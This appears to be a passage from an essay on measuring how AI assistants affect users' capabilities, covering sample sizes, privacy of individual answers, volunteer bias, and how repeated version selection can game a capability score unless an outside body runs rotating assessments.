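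More frequent measurement would reduce error but increase surveillance. Sensors in Ruth's kitchen could record every meal and every visitor, and she would hate them. Evaluation requires much less data. With a standard deviation of 0.20, answers from a random sample of 400 users are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.02, so a developer with a hundred thousand users doesn't need to monitor them all. Volunteers may be more capable than those who refuse, so the researchers should also record who declined. Neither Anna nor the provider's marketing staff should see individual answers.

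Developers can reasonably train assistants on conduct that can be checked in a single conversation, such as asking before deciding, and keep the measures of people's lives for judging the result. This separation can still weaken if a company tests twenty versions and releases whichever gets the highest capability score, because that selects for the score much as training would, only more slowly. An outside body could prevent this by running the assessments itself, changing the tasks each year, and telling the company which of its users' capabilities had declined without revealing the next tasks.
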